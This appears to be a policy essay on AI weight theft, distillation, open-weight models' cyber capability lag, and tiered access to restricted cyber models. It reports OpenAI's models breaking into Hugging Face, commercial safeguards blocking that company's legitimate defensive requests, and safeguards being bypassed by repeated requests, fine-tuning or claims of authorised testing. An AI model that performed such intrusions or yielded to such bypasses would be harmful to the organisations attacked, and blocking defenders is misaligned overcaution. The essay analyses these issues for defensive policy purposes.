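RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using existing products and standard practices. A lab that serves millions of customers has to connect its models to the internet. RAND proposed specialised hardware that holds the weights and can run the model but cannot release them, similar to the sealed devices banks use to protect encryption keys. Nobody had built such a device for large AI models at the time.

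A lab doesn't have to protect every model equally. It could keep its strongest unreleased models on an isolated network and serve customers with weaker ones. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which could be a step in this direction. But a lab's own researchers want to use the strongest model in their daily work, including on tasks that need the internet. The commercial cost would also rise as the gap between the isolated model and the one on sale widened.

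SL4 looks like a more realistic target for models that customers can use. Its requirements are demanding, and some would change how companies build data centres, but it does not require isolating the weights from the outside world. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of July 2027 to complete most of a list of security improvements, and has added goals for the physical security of its data centres as it builds more of its own. It has not promised that these measures will meet SL4. Even if they did, the most capable states could still steal the weights with an exceptional effort.

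Government-grade protection would not guarantee safety either. SL5 safeguards would resemble those for top-secret information, but the NSA and the CIA, which both hold such information, have lost hacking tools. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief. A lab in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies would find it much harder to keep its weights from its own government.

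#### Who would pay

Subsidies could correct part of the underspending that competition encourages. In the earlier example of a $50 million security measure, the lab would break even if a government paid $30 million, and the public would still gain far more than it spent. Governments can also offer expertise that labs cannot easily buy. RAND expects that reaching SL5 would take help from the national security community, which knows how foreign spies operate and has experience vetting staff for secret work.

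Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to improve. A legal minimum would also address Anthropic's reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally, at least for rivals in the same country. It would have to apply to weaker labs as well as the leaders. But a fixed list of measures could quickly become outdated, and RAND intended its lists as guidance, not as a standard for regulators to enforce.

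Another option is to require labs to publish more. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of their models. Publication lets outsiders compare labs' promises, but no lab can safely publish its weaknesses in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Inspectors with access to internal systems could check them without revealing them to attackers. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. If those evaluators also covered security, they could read the six redacted caveats and determine whether the company has reached SL3.

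## Spread without theft: copying, independent progress and open releases

A rival can catch up with a lab without stealing its weights, either by training a model on the outputs of the lab's service or by developing the same skills independently. The rival can then publish its own model's weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the model's ability to build complete exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

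### What distillation can copy

In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The company prepares a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants the student to learn. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and filters out the bad ones, for example by running any code to check that it works. It then trains the student to predict each saved reply one token at a time. The company needs only the teacher's replies and never sees its weights.

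Distillation saves money because the student model can skip most of the trial and error. If the student could solve a certain kind of programming problem once in 100 tries, it would need about 100 attempts to produce one good example to learn from, whereas a teacher model that succeeds half the time would need about two.

In distillation, the student model can learn only from what the teacher model writes, and developers usually hide much of a model's reasoning from users. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers move reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper. A student that has mostly seen successful work may also be bad at recovering from its own mistakes, which matters in a long attack. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors would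 complete a 32-step attack 72% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%.

Hacking is probably harder to copy than most skills, because labs try to stop their models from demonstrating it. A company that asks a closed model for exploits will run into refusals and filters, and may lose its accounts. The model will help far more with ordinary programming, which makes up a good part of hacking skill.

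Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fits this account. It rivalled leading American models on key general benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but British and American government testers found it far behind them at hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that a company using the public versions would have struggled to copy.

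However, a simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 may not have had enough training. Moonshot later reported that its next model became steadily better at hacking with more training.

Companies can also train cyber skills without distilling them from another model. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model can learn this way from its own successes, so blocking distillation would not prevent it, although a company that had already copied good programming skills would start from a stronger position.

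### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer might reach. A lab would therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts to find most of the copying.

The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and getting around safeguards to copy American models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

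On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about distillation that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CISA is the agency that helps protect American networks. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

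According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the labs' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of proxies to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Blocking one route achieves little if requests automatically move to another.

It is much less clear how much of the companies' progress came from copying. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". But labs typically train a model on trillions of tokens before they teach it specific skills. Ten billion copied tokens would be 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training set. That small share could still matter a lot, because a company can use the copied text late in training, when it teaches the model to reason and carry out long tasks.

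*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch from a strong model to a nearly leading one. It also credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own. This explanation seems more plausible than attributing everything to copying, especially since Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on hacking tasks.

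Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies that spend so much less probably could not stay only months behind without some help from the leaders' work. But that help can also come from published research and experienced recruits, so the difference in spending does not show how much the two companies copied.

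### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It reflects distillation, independent research and each developer's decision about when to publish. If the lag is short, a lab's restrictions on its own model will soon matter less, however others caught up.

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models with similar results.

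One set of tests had 70 tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

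AISI also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a leading hacking model even at release. AISI gave these results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they struggled with long jobs in general.

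The open models were much cheaper to run.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Each task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Each task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

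AISI based the figures on the developers' list prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The prices for range runs also don't reflect how far each model got. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because both models completed the same work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was still about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. At that price, an attacker with many easy targets could afford a lot of failures.

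#### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web programs.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
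|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, which the leading models achieved about half the time. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

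How far Kimi K3 lagged depends on whether the standard is one success or reliable success. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in April, and Kimi K3, an open model, did so once about three months later. But Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six, so Kimi K3 had not caught up in reliability.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3 came out. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios. Fasano and colleagues note that on 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the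 best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines results from several benchmarks. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Fasano and colleagues' comparison is therefore probably best read as a claim that both models can build complete exploits, not that they are equally good at it. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it was right to restrict its own model.

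#### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Open-weight model | Type of test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of several benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates are closer than they appear, because the 4-month figure comes from short tasks and the gap was almost 7 months on AISI's own range. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which supports the lower figure for that model. 4o4 AI reports a study that put an earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind. The study used several public benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten professionals helped estimate how long the tasks would take a human.

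The date of the comparison matters too. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the large jump in April, and warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat that jump. *How far behind are open models?* for this reason distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches, from the forward-looking lag, which is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody can know the forward-looking lag yet, and after a sudden jump at the frontier it can be much larger than the backward-looking one.

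Luck can also lengthen the measured lag between closed and open models. The first model to reach a given score often does so partly by chance. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to get an early lucky result.

General benchmarks are not a reliable substitute for hacking tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, shorter than its estimate for cyber ability. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, where it resembled a model from February 2026, than in overall ability, where it resembled one from December 2025. Developers train for different things, so a model can be well ahead in one area and behind in another.

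The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a six-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best open one.

### What a model that lags behind can still do

How dangerous an open model is depends on what it can break into, and being behind the frontier may not limit that much. Epoch AI researchers tested GLM-5.3 on a gap in how browsers distribute fixes (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before most users receive it, which gives attackers time to study it.

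GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit let an attacker read files on a victim's computer once the victim opened a web page. Each version cost about $1,000 to exploit, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic environment for the attacks. They spent about the same on Google Chrome and failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on another vulnerability that nobody had published, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. The experiment still shows that an open model can attack a well-maintained product used by about 200 million people. Most organisations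 run plenty of software that is easier to attack than Firefox.

GLM-5.3 is also fairly small, at 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Under the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, it would fit on three rented chips, which would cost about $6,600 a month. A group that couldn't afford to host a stolen frontier model might well be able to host this one, or it could pay a commercial host for only the tokens it used.

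### Why nobody can take back a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or ban anyone who has a copy. Filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so every copy includes that training. But the training mostly teaches the model when to refuse and does not erase what it knows about hacking. Someone with the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that such changes take far fewer resources than training a model from scratch.

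Attackers often need only simple methods to get past a model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The GLM-5.3 results come from Anthropic's tests of a competitor, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also found that its safeguards allowed exploit development.

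As a precaution, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to Baptista and Chen, it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The delay was useful for finding problems while Z.ai could still fix them, but two weeks is much shorter than the 43 days that the median organisation in Verizon's study took to fully fix a vulnerability.

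Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute them. A stricter licence might have influenced law-abiding companies, but it would not have stopped criminals. Even if Z.ai deleted its own copy, others could keep sharing theirs.

### Moonshot's attempt to publish less hacking ability

A developer has much more control over what goes into a model than over how people use it afterwards. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data before training the version it planned to release. It kept general programming data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

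According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks it practised on. The company removed both, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both left in. Each model had three attempts per task to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on.

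| Version of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| With the data removal | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The filtered version failed twice as often, but it could still write exploits for about four in five of the flaws, and Moonshot found it better at this than the original Kimi K3. Most of the skill evidently comes from general programming, so a developer that wanted to remove much more of it might have to accept a model that is worse at programming. Nobody had tried to retrain the tested model, either, and a buyer or criminal group with enough computing power could download the weights and train the model on security data.

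Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. No outside test of the filtered model appears to be public, so Moonshot's own benchmark is the only measure of how well the filtering worked. Outsiders would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison, and Moonshot has good reason not to release it.

According to Maier, Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Applying this standard to future releases would do little to slow the spread, because the measured lags are already longer than three months. Moonshot's comparison of hacking scores with and without such filtering is a more useful precedent. If other developers published the same comparison for their models, it would become clearer how much ability they could remove and what they gave up to remove it.

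Government rules could limit open releases further. AsiaOne reported that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The rules could keep the strongest Chinese models from becoming open if the final version treats publishing weights as an export and covers general-purpose models. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement.

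### What would be lost without open models

Open-weight models have benefits that a closed service can't fully replace. AISI notes that an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to a particular job. The developer can't later change or withdraw that copy. Some safety research also requires access to model weights. For a hospital or government office that must not send its code to a foreign company, an open model may be the only capable one it can use to look for vulnerabilities.

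Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced tools too. This is a reasonable objection to restricting such models to large organisations, because volunteers maintain much of the software those organisations rely on. Mozilla's chief technology officer raised the issue of price, telling Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

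When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

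Open release is likely to help capable defenders at once and others much more slowly, while criminals can start as soon as they download the weights. Hugging Face, an AI company, has staff who could put a model to work during an attack. A small hospital with the same free model would still need someone to run it, check its findings and install the fixes.

### What a thief gains over waiting

Open releases also lower the value of stealing a closed model. If open models are six months behind, a thief who steals a closed model on its release day gets its abilities six months before anyone could download something similar. Stealing it two months later reduces that lead to four months.

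The gain is larger if the thief steals a model the lab hasn't released. Labs test and use new models internally before selling them, and may never sell some. The last row of the table assumes a model as capable as those that labs will start selling in six months.

| What the thief steals | Gain with a 4-month lag | Gain with a 6-month lag | Gain with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model two months after release | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
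| A model on the day of release | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| A model three months before release | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| A model the lab never releases, six months ahead of any on sale | 10 months | 12 months | 16 months |

With a six-month lag and AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the model stolen two months after release could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open model could at that moment. The model that the lab never releases could handle tasks about 5.9 times as long. The real difference could be larger, because rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

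For most criminals, getting a model's capabilities four months early is probably not worth a difficult theft. They would have to get past a lab's security and then pay for expensive hardware, when they could wait for a free model that will do nearly as much. Meanwhile, they can use older open models or try to misuse a closed one through its developer's service. A state with its own AI companies may gain even less from theft, because it could get access to those companies' models before they publish the weights.

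But a few months is a long time in hacking. WannaCry began 28 days after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, and the AI-run campaign against a print-management product got into its first victim in less than four hours. Four months is almost three times the 43 days a full fix typically takes. A spy who gets into a network during that time can set up other ways back in and keep access long after everyone has a similar model.

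An unreleased model would be especially useful to a spy service, because the thief might be the only one outside the lab able to search for flaws with it. Once a lab releases a model, even to a limited group, defenders can use it to find some of the same flaws. A service that could steal each new model as the lab finished training it would keep its advantage for as long as it had access, however quickly open models caught up with the old ones.

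## Restricting who may use the most capable models

A lab can give defenders a new model months before criminals have anything similar, provided it can tell the two apart. Labs try to do this with access tiers, which are classes of users who may use a certain model, or some of its abilities, once the lab has vetted them. The weights stay on servers that the lab or its cloud partners control, so the lab can cut off anyone it catches misusing the model.

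### The schemes now in use

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations, while OpenAI tried to make its tools widely available for defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's approach.

Anthropic's scheme began as Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial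 Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger scheme that security teams can apply to join, and said Glasswing's members would move into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
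|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Mock attacks on those systems, research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

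All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the newest Mythos model, but they differ in how much of the work Anthropic's safeguards block. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for anyone outside a small group of organisations. Six months later, it began letting independent researchers with a passport and a paid account apply to use a successor for defensive work.

The vetting becomes stricter with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for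 the top tier. However, organisations only have to attest that they have the security controls, including the background checks that the two higher tiers require.

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. To catch misuse, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and its staff can review what the automated monitors flag. But some customers are exempt from this data retention. Anthropic plans to run its monitoring on records in those customers' own cloud storage, but that system is not yet generally available. Until it is, Anthropic would have much less data to examine if one of these customers lost control of an account.

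OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. By May it had three levels, which OpenAI illustrated with two requests about a published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one. That version refused to run the exploit against a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, agreed to. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to secure their accounts with a phishing-resistant login. OpenAI says it monitors for misuse, but its announcement does not give a retention period for records. OpenAI has since developed a GPT-6 Cyber model, which appears in the benchmark comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

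Google has not published how it chose the users of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, so outsiders can't compare its vetting with the others'.

Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The original Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards protect the public only if they detect dangerous requests, whoever sends them. According to Aspen Digital (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a reported way around these safeguards. After the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic described its tests of the same technique on weaker commercial models, which Aspen Digital took as indirect criticism of the ban.

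### What the schemes have found and fixed

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which did not release the raw data behind its first results. These figures cover flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own software and the results of a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious flaws found by the first 50 or so partners, by early June | More than 10,000 |
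| Anthropic | Possible flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | 23,019 |
| Anthropic | Open-source flaws confirmed as serious | 1,587 |
| Anthropic | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Anthropic | Open-source flaws patched | 75 |
| Mozilla | Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview and patched, by 21 April | 271 |

Mozilla's figure, reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), is the most convincing because Mozilla owns the code and did the counting and repairs itself. It is also more than three times the number of patches that resulted from Anthropic's entire open-source scan. The two counts may use different standards of severity, but a partner with staff who can fix its own code still seems to benefit much more from the model than a volunteer who receives a report from outside.

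Other outside evidence is less favourable. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw in curl, and the security company VulnCheck found fewer than half as many fixes in Anthropic's public ledger as on its dashboard in September.

Some of the benefit did not depend on the restricted model. The companies that patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks used Claude Security, a product that runs on a publicly available model, according to CyberScoop. Measuring Glasswing's contribution would require knowing how many of its partners' flaws a public model would have missed, and Anthropic has not published that comparison. OpenAI reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber had helped confirm serious vulnerabilities during early testing, but it gave no numbers.

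### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the access hard to doubt.

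One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising Bloomberg's account, writes that the group used this member's access and some leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The leaked information came from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had reportedly not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

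This was probably the incident in Anthropic's August risk report, in which contractors at data-labelling companies had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Two weeks also passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's story, and both accounts involve a vendor and came to light in April. The Next Web, which covered the risk report, does not connect them. Anthropic said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

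A shorter list of partners would not have prevented the April leak, because the access began on the first day and came through a contractor to Anthropic. In general, though, each new partner makes a leak more likely. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

Anthropic's contractors far outnumbered its partners' security teams. The same risk report says that about 50,000 people on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models, had used models without the usual biological safeguards over eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but the setting that turned off the safeguards also turned off logging, so no one was reviewing the conversations. Most of them would never have had access to Mythos Preview, but the figures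 show that a lab's models can be available to many people who aren't on its carefully chosen list of partners.

Lindner also concluded that if a group of hobbyists could break in, China must already have done so. There is no public evidence that it had. But Anthropic admitted that before April a hostile actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and an intelligence service would be better than an online forum at placing someone there.

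### Stolen accounts and ordinary accounts

Attackers have done serious damage without the restricted models. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. Anthropic described that campaign in November 2025, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, found that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted the same approach.

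One was a Russian-speaking operator whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected to Ukraine or European governments, and used AI at every stage. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents changed the malware until the product no longer detected it. The toolkit included DarkSword, the iPhone kit that criminals had also started using.

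Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole an API key, a code that lets software use a paid AI service, while breaking into a victim's systems. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This is much like the resold access that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November. In both cases the account is in a legitimate customer's name, so checking customers' identities when they sign up does little to stop the attacker.

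Anthropic's new tiers deal with this fairly directly. Keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will not allow them at all. The seven-day limit would have ended a three-week attack with one stolen key at least two weeks sooner. It would help less against an intruder who was still inside the customer's network and could steal each replacement key.

All the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's ordinary models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models from December 2025 to August 2026. This is encouraging, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Few people had access to Mythos in that period, and Fable launched only in June. The first real test of the wider access tiers began in October.

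#### Attackers who claim to be defenders

Many requests look the same whether the person sending them is a defender or a criminal. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker, who was not especially skilled, presented the work as an authorised security test. The security firm OALABS examined more than 1,000 sessions and found that GPT-5.2 had flagged only one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 only nine.

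Uren concludes that a developer cannot distinguish security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. This counts against relying on refusals alone. It is also a good argument for tiered access, because a developer that has checked who its users are and what work they do has at least some evidence of their intent. The hacker in Ethiopia would probably have struggled to pass a check that required an accreditation or a client reference.

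Vetting users doesn't show who owns the systems they attack. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A dishonest team could give the same confirmation, and Anthropic would then have to notice the misuse in its records.

People with real professional records can also have bad intentions. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Bounty hunters are among the people Defense Access is meant for. Peter Williams, who stole exploits from Trenchant, would have had better credentials than most applicants. There is no publicly known case of an approved user committing a crime with one of the restricted cyber models, but Cobalt Strike's vendor also vetted its customers,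 and criminals still obtained the product. AI developers can at least revoke access, whereas a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike keeps working.

### Who is left out, and who decides

Glasswing's first members were mostly large technology companies. IAPS noted in April that the scheme seemed to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power grids and water plants. IAPS also could not tell how much of the help reached open-source maintainers. Walden (2026) wrote in *Former national cyber director* that, unlike large companies, most of the local agencies that run many American water and power systems can't afford to update their equipment to withstand AI-assisted attacks.

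The usual answer is that a hospital can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. This justifies starting with companies whose software is widely used. But such updates don't fix a hospital's own configuration mistakes, or flaws in old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, which is at most 0.2% of that number if it is at least 100,000.

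The newer tiers meet part of this objection, since an individual maintainer can now apply. The price has also fallen by about two thirds, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. But a small water utility still needs someone who can use the model and act on its findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into the security tools that defenders of hospitals and utilities already use. This seems more promising for organisations with no security staff.

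Restrictions can also shut out defenders during an attack. Aspen Digital reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's requests for help, so it turned to an open-weight model. The intruding agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target for Defense Access, a company that applied after discovering such an attack might not be approved until the attack was nearly over. Organisations would have to apply before they need access, and many small ones won't think to do so.

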